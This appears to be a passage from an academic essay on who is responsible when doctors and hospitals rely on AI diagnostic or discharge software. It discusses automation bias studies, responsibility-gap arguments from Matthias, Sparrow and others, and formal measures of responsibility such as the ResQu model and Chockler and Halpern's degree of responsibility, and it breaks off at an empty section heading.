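It can be hard to tell whether a doctor still has an independent view after seeing an AI system's advice. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainees why they had revised their mammogram readings after seeing an AI system's output. Some of those who changed a classification said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. Those who changed only their level of confidence mostly said that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A trainee who looks at the image again has new grounds for her opinion. If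 she instead becomes more confident only because she trusts the AI, and then signs the report, it may seem that two readers agreed when only one had grounds for confidence.

An obvious remedy is for the doctor to record her opinion before she sees the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, tested this with 70 clinicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with theirs. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82 per cent when they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent using ordinary resources. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Since the AI was usually right, giving it more influence would tend to raise the average score, so the result does not show which order protects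 patients better when the AI is wrong. Among clinicians who answered first, consulting the AI made the final diagnosis or next steps worse in 8 per cent of cases.

The AI's opinion was not always independent either. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of the cases where the clinician went first, and in 3 per cent of those where the AI went first. If the radiologist tells a language model that she sees no bleed and it agrees, it may only be repeating her opinion. She should then give that agreement little weight, though it may well make her more confident.

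### Time and power to reject the advice

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether an overseer is able to intervene from whether a useful intervention is available. The overseer's ability depends on her authority, her skill, her willingness to act and her understanding of the situation. The radiologist may have all of these and still be unable to help if refusing the discharge would leave the patient in a corridor with nobody to monitor her.

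Disagreeing with the software also takes time. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study in which the median reading time rose by 74 seconds when the software had wrongly flagged a scan and by 65 seconds when it had missed a bleed. For the radiologist who has 72 seconds for each recommendation, one disagreement takes about as long as an extra case. She is free to disagree, but each time she does, she has less time for other patients.

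In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an overseer has fewer options. They asked 274 laypeople to supervise a simulated delivery drone on ten flights. On each flight the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the screen showed six possible actions. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six, or from only four, two or one, because an AI system had greyed out the rest as unsafe. They had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. A correct action was available on each of the first nine flights, but on the tenth every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one crash.

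Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. Those with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the other three groups did not differ significantly. Participants with one action also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had understood it less. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between groups. Faas and colleagues say in their abstract that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ either, but their results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

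This suggests that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a real choice seems to remain. But removing only some of the bad options did not improve decisions much. Only the group with a single option made significantly better decisions than the others, and its members could only accept or reject the AI's recommendation. Across all four groups, participants rejected all the actions offered in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

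Felt responsibility is a poor measure of actual responsibility. On the last flight, no available action could have saved the drone, so participants with six options had no more power to prevent the crash than those with one, but they felt more responsible. Their feelings depended on how much choice they seemed to have. A company could exploit this by giving overseers several useless buttons, and Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. People can also feel too little responsibility, as when a radiologist skims a scan and feels none because the software had cleared it. The statement participants rated is ambiguous as well, since being "responsible for the crash" can mean having caused it or deserving blame for it.

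Overseers' sense of responsibility could still matter if people who feel less responsible take less care, but the experiment did not test that. A participant with one option is also in a somewhat different position from a radiologist who can only approve or reject a discharge. The radiologist could have kept the woman in hospital by rejecting the discharge, but rejecting the drone's last option would not have resolved the emergency. An overseer who can only approve or reject can have a real choice if both responses lead to a useful outcome and she has time to decide between them.

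### Whether weak oversight excuses the overseer or implicates the designer

When an overseer could not reasonably have done better, she has an ordinary excuse. A radiologist who had 72 seconds per scan and no information about the software's weakness on thin bleeds lacked the control and knowledge that blame requires. Her excuse leaves open whether anyone else is to blame.

The manager who set the radiologist's workload is responsible for that decision whether or not the radiologist has an excuse. Another reading of the same facts is that her responsibility moves to whoever designed her role, but it doesn't have to move if responsibility does not come in a fixed amount.

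There is good evidence that designers have some of the necessary control. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a traffic light and derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9. If a change to the screen can make doctors better at handling wrong advice, a developer or hospital that never considers such changes cannot blame every failure on the doctor's carelessness.

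*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that human oversight should include decisions made before an AI agent acts. The paper considers agents that take long series of small actions. If a person approves each action, the agent loses its purpose, and if she only reviews the overall pattern, she may notice the harm too late. Before the agent starts, the person in charge should therefore set its rules, values and conditions for handing over to a human, and she should revise them after inspecting what it did. These steps are meant to supplement supervision during the work. The paper holds that someone who had this earlier opportunity to take precautions owes an answer for any resulting harm, even without being at fault, and calls this strict moral answerability.

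Baum and colleagues' account also helps to locate a failure. Suppose the discharge agent sent home a patient on blood thinners before a doctor had opened the scan, which it should never do. If the hospital never made a rule against this, the failure was one of specification. If an engineer put the rule into a form that recognised only some brands of the drug, it was one of translation. If the agent broke a clear rule, it was one of compliance, and if the agent had broken the rule many times before with nobody reading the logs, it was one of inspection. An investigator would look to different people in each case.

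The people who made earlier decisions may not have chosen freely or well either. A hospital manager may misjudge how much to trust a developer's accuracy figures, have no independent test to compare them with, and lack the power to refuse a system that the hospital's owners have already bought. But the manager usually has weeks to decide and can ask for advice, so ignorance and haste are weaker excuses for the manager than for a radiologist in the middle of a shift.

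### Blame for careless deference

Doctors can still deserve blame for deferring carelessly. They probably don't choose automation bias, but people don't choose to forget things either, and a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy still seems blameworthy. A radiologist who knows she tends to agree with the software can take precautions, such as asking which bleeds it misses, looking again at the surface of the brain when a patient takes blood thinners, or telling the hospital that 72 seconds is not enough.

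However, deference is not always careless. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss a hypothetical 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system that performs about as well as doctors recommends a full dose of blood thinner, while the patient's doctor prefers to monitor the clot. Some philosophers think the doctor should defer to a system that performs at least as well as she does, others that she should be able to overrule it, and others that she should ask a colleague. Pozzi and colleagues argue that none of these policies suits every disagreement. The system can compare the patient with many similar ones, but the doctor has heard the patient's fears about the drug, which the system may be unable to take into account. They also worry that a doctor who defers may be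 unable to tell the patient why the treatment was chosen.

This suggests that we should judge a doctor by her reasons for deferring in the particular case, not by whether she deferred. The radiologist who let an all-clear reduce her estimate from 30 to 4.5 per cent had a good reason if she had sound evidence that the software was reliable on thin bleeds. If she merely assumed it was reliable, whether she was careless depends on what she could have found out.

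In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more often than the right one when the advice was wrong. A radiologist who makes the same mistake may therefore be doing no worse than her most experienced colleagues would, which normally helps to excuse her. A whole profession can fall into careless habits, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it makes carelessness harder to infer from the mistake alone. The case against her is much stronger if the hospital had warned her that the software often misses thin bleeds, she had time to look again, and she saw the line and signed anyway because the software is usually right.

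## The argument that no one is responsible, and the replies

If the radiologist has a good excuse for missing the bleed, the woman will look for someone else to blame. Some philosophers think that with certain kinds of software she may find nobody. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued this about machines that learn, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, about weapons that choose their own targets. Their reasoning has four premises:

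1. An AI system causes a harm.
2. The system is not a moral agent, so it is not responsible for the harm.
3. No person or organisation had enough control over what the system did, or enough knowledge of what it would do, to be responsible for the harm.
4. Someone ought to be responsible for the harm.

The first three premises imply that nobody is responsible, and the fourth makes this a problem. Together they describe a responsibility gap.

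### Learning machines and autonomous weapons

People normally divide responsibility for a machine between its maker and its user. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. This division works because the maker and the user both know what a candle should do. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules during use, so neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do. Matthias describes a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. A system that learns by trial and error must make some errors to improve, so an error doesn't necessarily mean that the programmer did poor work.

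Matthias also discusses a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this led to more false alarms, which can cause healthy people great distress and expense. A pathologist who checked each result could take responsibility for it. But the program is meant for places without a pathologist, and Matthias remarks that if every machine could have an expert to control it, "nobody would need the machine in the first place".

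Sparrow imagines a pilotless aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He argues that the programmers are not responsible, because they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot predict the choices of a system that learns from experience. The commander accepted a risk by sending it out, as commanders do when they fire artillery that may land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison is good enough for the weapons of 2007, but not for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the commander would then be answering for choices she did not control. He thinks the machine cannot be responsible either, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their officers to control but not mature enough to be responsible for what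 they do.

Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines, so moral practice and the law must find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow thinks using the weapons would be wrong. He argues that respect for enemies requires someone to be responsible for the decision to kill them, and that their families are entitled to know who that was and why they did it.

### What the system's autonomy changes

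The first premise is true in most of these cases, but people can also help cause the same harm, as the hospital does when it decides to let the software discharge patients. Most people in this debate accept the second premise, at least for present systems. The problem lies in how Sparrow uses the machine's autonomy to support the third. Sparrow says that holding programmers responsible for an autonomous system would be like holding parents responsible for children who have left their care. But grown children are moral agents who can take over responsibility for their own lives, and software that merely acts without review can't do that, so its independence gives its makers a much weaker excuse.

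The comparison with child soldiers avoids this difficulty, but it may support the opposite conclusion. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses a similar example to argue that people would blame the officer, who armed a child knowing that civilians might die and that he could not prevent it. His lack of control does not fully excuse him. However, he also did wrong by sending a child to fight, and a hospital that installs good software has done nothing comparable. The example therefore does not show that whoever deploys a system is to blame for its errors.

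### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Most critics attack the third premise. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares people who rely on a system they know will sometimes err, as the hospital's managers did, to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not steer during the seizure or know when it would come, but he chose to drive knowing the risk. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for looking back to an earlier choice, made when the person still had the control and knowledge he later lacked.

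Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) denies that technology creates a gap. Vallor and Vierkant's *Find the Gap* (2024) reports his point that we already hold people accountable for dogs that bite, although dogs are unpredictable and not responsible for what they do. We can also demand that a system do better in future without first deciding that anyone deserves to suffer.

Matthias anticipated the appeal to known risks. Even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, errors are still possible, so Matthias thinks the figure does not help settle who is responsible. But the driver with epilepsy also faced only a risk, not a certainty, and he should have taken it seriously. We ordinarily judge carelessness by what people knew about risks, and Matthias gives no good reason to require more when the risk comes from a machine.

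Unlike the driver, the hospital's managers may have done nothing wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients with a bleed, the hospital's radiologists would miss 80 and the software would miss 50, with 20 patients missed by both. The software would then catch 60 bleeds that the radiologists would have missed, but miss 30 that they would have caught. If the hospital cannot afford to have every scan read twice, its managers may be right to use the software, even though they foresee the 30 missed bleeds and could prevent them by keeping the radiologists. If they are right and the woman is one of the 30, tracing leads to people who meet the control and knowledge conditions but did nothing wrong. The third premise is then false, even though nobody deserves blame.

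Tracing therefore requires an earlier choice that was wrong when someone made it. Such a choice would be easier to find if the 30 were mostly people on blood thinners with thin bleeds, because the hospital could have sent those patients' scans to a radiologist and left the rest to the software. If nobody asked which patients the software was failing, the woman has a much stronger complaint.

Matthias's argument also applies mainly to software that keeps learning while in use. If the developer freezes a program before release, the hospital can test the exact program that will read its scans, and the results remain a good guide to its performance as long as the patients and scanners stay much the same. But a frozen program can still be opaque, meaning that nobody can say how it reaches its answers.

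### The deferential radiologist

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, argue that opacity creates responsibility gaps in medicine. In their main example, a radiologist suspects a tumour on an X-ray is malignant, but a program that has proved more accurate than radiologists reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. The radiologist knows the program is more likely to be right, perhaps because it has corrected him before, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. The radiologist would have trusted his own judgement if he had worked alone.

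One response holds whoever delegated the task responsible. Lang and colleagues discuss a version from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, in which hospital staff who have a program run a lottery for scarce resources are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board. They reply that the staff had already decided to leave the matter to chance and the program only carried out that decision, whereas the radiologist was still working out what to do with a program's help. They find it strange that he should bear all the responsibility when he was collaborating with the program.

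That reply seems to assume that there is a fixed amount of responsibility, and that the program would bear part of it if it could. Without this assumption, the radiologist and the developer are each responsible to whatever degree their own conduct warrants. Lang and colleagues also object that many people contribute to a real diagnosis, so a chain of causes does not lead to any one of them. But it could lead to several people who are each at fault.

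Their more promising argument is about duties. Doctors ought to guard against mistakes, explain their diagnoses, answer for harm and stop the same error from happening again. Lang and colleagues think an opaque program may make each of these impossible, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. This is most plausible for explanation, because the radiologist cannot tell the family why the program called the tumour benign. It is less plausible for preventing a repeat, because after such a death the hospital can send similar tumours to a second reader, and the developer can retrain the program without knowing exactly what went wrong. Lang and colleagues themselves ask developers to use errors in this way.

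They also hold doctors and hospitals responsible for choosing to rely on a program whose workings they cannot inspect. This is close to tracing, except that they think the choice was right, so nobody deserves blame for it. They propose that the developer, the hospital and its staff each voluntarily take on part of the responsibility.

The example doesn't give enough detail to settle whether the radiologist was blameless. Suppose he put the chance of cancer at 60 per cent, and an all-clear from the program divides the odds by nine, as in the earlier calculation for head scans. The chance would still be about 14 per cent. If the same 10 per cent threshold applies to a biopsy, he should have recommended one. He was right to believe that the tumour was probably benign, but he was wrong to leave it alone and may well deserve blame. If he had started at 40 per cent, the all-clear would have lowered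 the chance to about 7 per cent, and leaving the tumour alone would have been reasonable.

### Opaque advice as an excuse

In *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, Giubilini (2025) considers cases in which a doctor receives opaque advice and makes the final decision. Tigard and the philosopher Alex London had pointed out that medicine was opaque long before AI. A radiologist may be unable to say why a shadow looked wrong to her, or may have a bias she is unaware of. Doctors also prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, and in all these cases we still expect them to answer for the results.

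According to Giubilini, a doctor whose patient suffers because of a diagnostic program's mistake owes an account of what she did. She might say that the program was better at diagnosis than she was and that she relied on it in the patient's interest. That may be a perfectly good answer, but she still owes it. Giubilini concludes that if a doctor's responsibility means owing such an account, AI need not create a gap in responsibility, but if it means deserving blame, there may be nobody who is responsible.

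Lang and colleagues would object that following accepted practice does not settle whether the practice is good enough. Giubilini asks what more the doctor should have done if the program was more likely than she was to diagnose the patient correctly. Anyone who says that responsibility is missing should be able to say what someone was responsible for doing. Perhaps patients are entitled to some minimum level of accuracy, or to more of a doctor's time. In that case, the health system may have failed the patient by providing too few doctors, and the people who run it are the ones to question.

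By this reasoning, opacity alone does not excuse the deferential radiologist, but the argument does not directly cover the version of the woman's case in which no doctor opened the images. Giubilini suggests that similar points may apply to the health system as a whole in that case, and leaves the question for further work.

### Nobody to face the patient

Vallor and Vierkant think the argument about control and knowledge misses the real problem. They cite psychological experiments in which hunger, hidden biases or a briefly shown flag affected people's choices without their noticing. They acknowledge that some of these findings are disputed. But if limited self-knowledge and control were enough to create a responsibility gap, many ordinary human decisions would have one too.

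Vallor and Vierkant compare two diagnostic errors, each of which leaves a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a doctor makes the error and cannot explain why, even in hindsight. In the second, the patient uploads test results and receives a diagnosis from an autonomous system. A medical professional on a team with engineers and data scientists checks samples of the system's output but never meets the patient. Vallor and Vierkant say that only the first patient knows who must answer for the error.

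They attribute the difference to mutual vulnerability. The patient's health depends on the doctor, but the doctor also risks her reputation, her job and the pain of facing someone she has harmed. In their view, being responsible is a skill that people must keep practising through such encounters. The patient's distress may make the doctor check her judgement more carefully next time. The evaluator in the second case never encounters that distress, and software cannot feel it.

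To support this, they vary the second case so that one medic invented, built and deployed the system alone. This medic may have no idea why the system made the error but plainly must answer for it. But the variation doesn't quite isolate vulnerability, because the medic also made every decision about designing, testing and using the system, whereas in the original case these decisions were spread over a team. Someone who believes in tracing could say that the medic is responsible because of that earlier control.

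A person can also be responsible without being vulnerable in this way. A radiologist who skims a scan is to blame even if she doesn't care about the patient's anger. The gap Vallor and Vierkant have found is therefore better understood as a gap in how people hold one another responsible than as an absence of anyone who is responsible. It can exist even when the fault is obvious. The woman might read in a report that the developer tested the software badly, receive her compensation, and still never meet anyone involved.

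Giving the woman somebody to talk to would not be enough. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent facing stranded passengers, who did not cause their problem and cannot solve it. The passengers know it would be unfair to be angry with the agent, and the agent has little to learn from their anger. If a hospital sent a receptionist to apologise for the discharge software, the woman and the receptionist would be in the same position.

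### Whether someone ought to be responsible

Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. In his example, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks why harms caused by autonomous systems should worry us more than accidents like this, even if they do leave responsibility gaps.

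*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* considers two reasons for wanting someone to be responsible. One is to prevent the harm from happening again, but a programmer may be able to correct the software without anyone deserving punishment. The other is to affirm the victim's worth, and the chapter replies that a funeral can do this too. The first reply is reasonable as long as somebody has a motive to make the correction. The second is less satisfying because a funeral expresses that the dead person mattered, but not that anyone wronged them. If someone lost the use of an arm through another person's carelessness, holding a ceremony instead of blaming that person would add to the insult.

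The third and fourth premises are hard to hold together, though. The better the evidence that everyone took proper care, the more the injury looks like an accident, and no one has to be to blame for an accident. Sparrow's example seems different because bombing surrendering soldiers would be a war crime if a person did it, so we feel that a crime has taken place and that someone must be guilty of it. A missed bleed doesn't create this impression, because careful people miss bleeds too.

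Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that nobody can believe in a responsibility gap and be indifferent to it, just as there can't be calamities that bother no one. This is right if "gap" means that responsibility that should exist is missing. Königs could then drop the word and say that some harms only appear to leave a gap. Defining "gap" would not settle the remaining disagreement, which is about which harms really call for someone to be responsible.

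In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic, in that every option sacrifices something important. Suppose a doctor must decide which of two patients gets the last monitored bed. Whichever she chooses, she may feel for years that she betrayed the other. She could pass the decision to a colleague, but then the colleague would bear that burden. Danaher counts it as an advantage that a machine could make the choice without anyone having to bear the burden.

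Di Nucci's dartboard example suggests an objection. Someone has to decide whether the machine that allocates the bed will favour the younger patient, the sicker one or the one who arrived first, and that person is as responsible for the rule as if they had applied it themselves. The patient who is refused the bed may also want reasons from someone who can be asked to reconsider. Danaher's point still has some force, because choosing a rule in advance is probably less painful than choosing between two frightened people. But the machine mostly relieves the feeling of responsibility. If hospital staff come to believe that nobody is responsible for the rule, they may stop asking whether it is fair.

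### Four gaps at different levels of autonomy

The replies so far concern several kinds of responsibility, and an answer to one may not answer another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The last column of the table applies their distinctions to the woman's case.

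| Gap | What is missing | When it could open |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | At any level, if everyone whose choices mattered took proper care |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to understand their own conduct and explain it to one another | From augmentative software upwards, when a doctor relies on a score or recommendation that she cannot explain |
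| Public accountability | Citizens' ability to get an explanation from a public body | At any level in a public hospital, but especially at Levels II and III, where the software's threshold becomes the hospital's discharge policy |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duties to prevent harm, and their ability and motivation to fulfil them | At any level, for example when a radiologist looks less carefully because the software has already looked |

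A gap in culpability can arise even at Level I, if the radiologist had good reason to accept the all-clear and the developer had tested the software well. A gap is more likely at Level III in one respect, because there is no longer a doctor who might have been careless with the scan. But letting software act alone also requires more care from the people who test and monitor it, so they have more ways to fall short.

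When there is a gap in active responsibility, somebody is often culpable. Suppose the hospital and the developer each assume that the other is counting missed bleeds. Neither is doing its duty, and the woman can blame both if either could easily have asked the other. By contrast, software that clearly explained its reasoning would narrow the gap in moral accountability, but there would still be nobody to blame if everyone had been careful.

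### Where the argument is strongest

The argument is most convincing when people could not have foreseen even the kind of error involved. Suppose the Level III software has worked well for two years. Then the manufacturer of the hospital's scanner changes how it sharpens images, making thin bright lines slightly fainter. The difference is too small for a person to notice, but it causes the software to miss the lines. The developer tests the software every month and doctors reread a sample of the scans, but the woman arrives on the first night after the change. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for what happens to her, although a sceptic would ask why the developer had not expected scanner changes to cause trouble.

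Something similar could happen to a radiologist whose screen had a hidden fault, and most people would call that an accident. The main difference is scale, since a faulty screen affects one reader, while the software might send patients home from 200 hospitals before anyone discovers the problem. By the second week, people at the developer and in those hospitals will have had many chances to notice, so a culpability gap that existed on the first night may have closed.

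Sparrow's demand that someone be responsible for every decision to kill is also harder to apply to medicine than it first seems. Enemy soldiers gain nothing from the weapon that threatens them, but the woman may have been safer overall in a hospital that used the software, even though it failed her that night, and she might have agreed to its use beforehand. If the software made head injuries more dangerous for people on blood thinners and less dangerous for everyone else, she has a reason to reject it that other patients lack. But the hospital could have looked for that difference.

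Matthias's general claim is therefore too strong, because a system's unpredictability does not by itself excuse the people who chose to use it. But careful people can still use a system and cause a serious injury for which nobody deserves blame, as they can with ordinary drugs and machines.

A version of the argument that depends on many small faults may matter more in practice. Suppose the developer tested the software on few thin bleeds, as its competitors did, and mentioned this on page 60 of the manual. The hospital's buyer skimmed the manual, and the manager who approved automatic discharge assumed that the buyer had read it. Each was slightly careless and deserves a little blame. None of their faults seems to match the loss of an arm, so the woman may reasonably feel that nobody has answered for it. List had the same kind of worry about the ferry disaster, and it gives her a reason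 to direct her complaint at the developer and the hospital as organisations.

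## Measuring each party's share

If the developer, the buyer and the manager each made a small mistake, the woman may want to know how much of the harm to attribute to each. Engineers and computer scientists have proposed formulas for questions like this, but the formulas often disagree because they measure different things. Some measure how much a person affects decisions over many cases, some measure how close a party came to deciding one outcome, and some measure how much riskier a choice was than the alternatives, given what the agent believed.

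### The uncertainty that a doctor adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of a person's causal responsibility when working with an automated system. It uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If the possible actions have probabilities p, their entropy H is minus the sum of p × log₂ p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The person's share is

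H(action, given all the automation's variables) ÷ H(action).

The "action" is what is finally done, considered over many cases. The automation's variables are everything it measured, concluded and chose. Douer and Meyer attribute to the person any uncertainty about the action that remains once all of these variables are known.

Suppose a hospital treats half its patients and discharges the other half, so the uncertainty about the action is 1 bit. A doctor working without software accounts for all of it and has a share of 1. If the software acts alone, its output removes all the uncertainty, so the human share is 0. Now suppose the software recommends each action equally often and the doctor departs from either recommendation in 10 per cent of cases. The remaining uncertainty is

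−(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9) = 0.47 bits,

which gives her a share of 0.47. If she departs in 2 per cent of cases, her share is 0.14.

The share is therefore very different from the percentage of cases in which she disagrees. It also depends on how common each action is. If the software recommended treatment for only one patient in ten and she departed from 2 per cent of its recommendations, her share would be 0.27, because there would be less uncertainty to begin with.

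Douer and Meyer's example is a weapon that identifies targets and a person who decides whether to fire. They assume that the person is rational, knows how reliable the weapon is and values the outcomes as its designers do. If the weapon is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the person's share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent, and if it is more than three times as good, the share is close to 0. If the two are equally good, the person's share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor. The share rises if the person and the designers disagree strongly about how bad each mistake is, because the person then has reason to overrule even a very accurate weapon.

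They also find that the share can be the same whether a system waits for approval or goes ahead unless someone stops it. By this measure, a doctor's share could be the same with Level I software as with Level II. But the model leaves out time and assumes that the person always decides, so it doesn't capture how the two levels differ when the doctor is called away.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to a cheese factory. When an alert reports that a milk tank is empty, the operator can start cleaning it or check inside first. Cleaning a full tank wastes about 5,040 shekels' worth of milk and detergent, while checking an empty one costs 750 shekels in lost production. The alert is right 99.975 per cent of the time, and the operator's own impression is right about 90 per cent of the time. After an alert, even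 if the operator thinks the tank is full, it is empty in 99.775 per cent of cases, so the expected cost is about 748 shekels for checking and 11 for cleaning. The operator should therefore always obey the alert, which gives the operator a share of responsibility of 0. However, when managers were asked about a ruined tank, they held the operator fully responsible.

The operator may still have been to blame on that occasion, despite the zero. In the case the managers considered, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank usually lasts four hours. An operator who knew this had a much better reason than usual to check.

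### Why a larger share may not mean better judgement

Suppose two doctors each overrule the software in 10 per cent of cases, one when she sees something it has missed and the other whenever a ten-sided die lands on 1. If both overrule each recommendation equally often, both have a share of 0.47. A doctor who ignored the software and tossed a coin for every patient would have a share of 1.

A radiologist who reads every scan carefully and always agrees with the software has a share of 0, the same as one who approves everything unread. Their approval rates are also the same. The rest of the total is therefore not the software's own share, because it includes everything the careful radiologist would have got right alone.

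An experiment confirms that a larger share of responsibility can accompany worse decisions. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to judge from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective. A red or green light also indicated whether the item was defective. The two kinds of rectangle were easy to tell apart for half the students and hard for the other half. Each student worked with two lights, one that was right 87 per cent of the time and one that was right 69 per cent of the time.

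| Rectangles | Light | Share with the best strategy | Students' actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to tell apart | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard to tell apart | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy to tell apart | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy to tell apart | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

Students with the hard rectangles and the accurate light had almost four times the best share. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. The radiologists made a similar mistake when they gave an AI system's predictions too little weight. A hospital that tried to raise its doctors' shares might encourage this mistake.

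### Scoring a single decision

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, introduce two scores for a single past decision. The first compares the person's final estimate with the estimates suggested by the system's output alone and by the person's own observations alone. The closer the final estimate is to the system's, the smaller the person's share of the information. The second, which they call reasonability, compares the expected utility of the chosen action with that of the best available action.

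In one example, a system reports a signal, which implies a 72 per cent chance that one is present. The person's own observation implies only a 1 per cent chance, and combining the two correctly gives 8 per cent. The person rejects the alert, but a signal is present. The person supplied 79 per cent of the information, and the decision has a reasonability of 1, the highest possible score, despite the bad result.

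The radiologist who saw the thin bright line put the chance of a bleed at 30 per cent, then lowered it to 4.5 per cent after the software's all-clear. The all-clear alone would have implied a chance of about 1.2 per cent. By this method, she supplied a little over a fifth of the information. Sending the woman home has a reasonability of 1, because 4.5 per cent is below the treatment threshold of 10 per cent.

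Reasonability avoids the objection about the ten-sided die because it depends on whether there was a good reason for the decision. It equals e raised to the power of the chosen action's expected utility minus that of the best action. The score for any decision other than the best one therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. For a patient with a 20 per cent chance of a bleed, treatment has an expected loss of 0.8 and discharge has one of 1.8, so discharge has a reasonability of e⁻¹, or 0.37. Multiplying all the utilities by ten leaves the preferences unchanged but lowers the score to 0.00005. The score means little unless everyone has agreed on a unit beforehand.

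### How close a party came to deciding the outcome

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern start from the idea that an act caused an outcome if, perhaps after some other changes to the situation, the outcome would have depended on that act. They define a party's degree of responsibility as

1/(k + 1),

where k is the fewest other changes needed before the party's act alone decides the outcome. A party whose act was not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter scores 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to change their votes before one supporter's vote mattered, so each scores 1/6.

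Suppose a hospital misses a bleed only if the doctor and the software both miss it. When both do, either could have prevented the harm by catching the bleed, with no other change needed, so k is 0 and each scores 1. Now suppose a patient has needless surgery if either the doctor or the software recommends it, and both do. The doctor's recommendation would have been decisive only if the software had not recommended surgery, and the same is true in reverse. Each needs one other change, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2.

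The scores total 2 for the missed bleed, 1 for the surgery and 11/6 for the eleven voters. These different totals fit the view that responsibility does not come in a fixed amount. If the developer, the buyer and the manager could each have prevented the woman's injury by being more careful, each scores 1, however small the carelessness was.

A high score also does not indicate fault. If the model of the woman's case includes the kitchen floor, and she would not have fallen on a different floor, then the floor scores 1 too. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the formula to find parts of a computer system whose failure would be critical. They say the measure might have been better named "degree of criticality" and that it deliberately leaves out intentions and alternative actions, both of which seem necessary for moral questions.

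One paper considers giving more weight to larger contributions. In its example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. The paper gives each person a score of 1/2 before weighting, but by its own definition each should score 1, since the porch would have held without either load. The weighted formula also gives each person 1, so it cannot distinguish a large contribution from a small one when both were necessary.

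The result can also depend on the definition of causation. Suppose the doctor in the surgery case copies the software. The 2004 definition gives the software a score of 1 and the doctor 1/2, but under Halpern's later revision, the doctor's recommendation is not a cause. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) discusses a similar objection to the revised version, in which gang members obey their leader's order to join in a murder. If only the leader counts as a cause, the others seem to escape responsibility by being obedient. In the missed-bleed case, however, a doctor who copies the software is still a cause, because a correct report from her would have saved the woman's arm.

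### Adding what the agent believed

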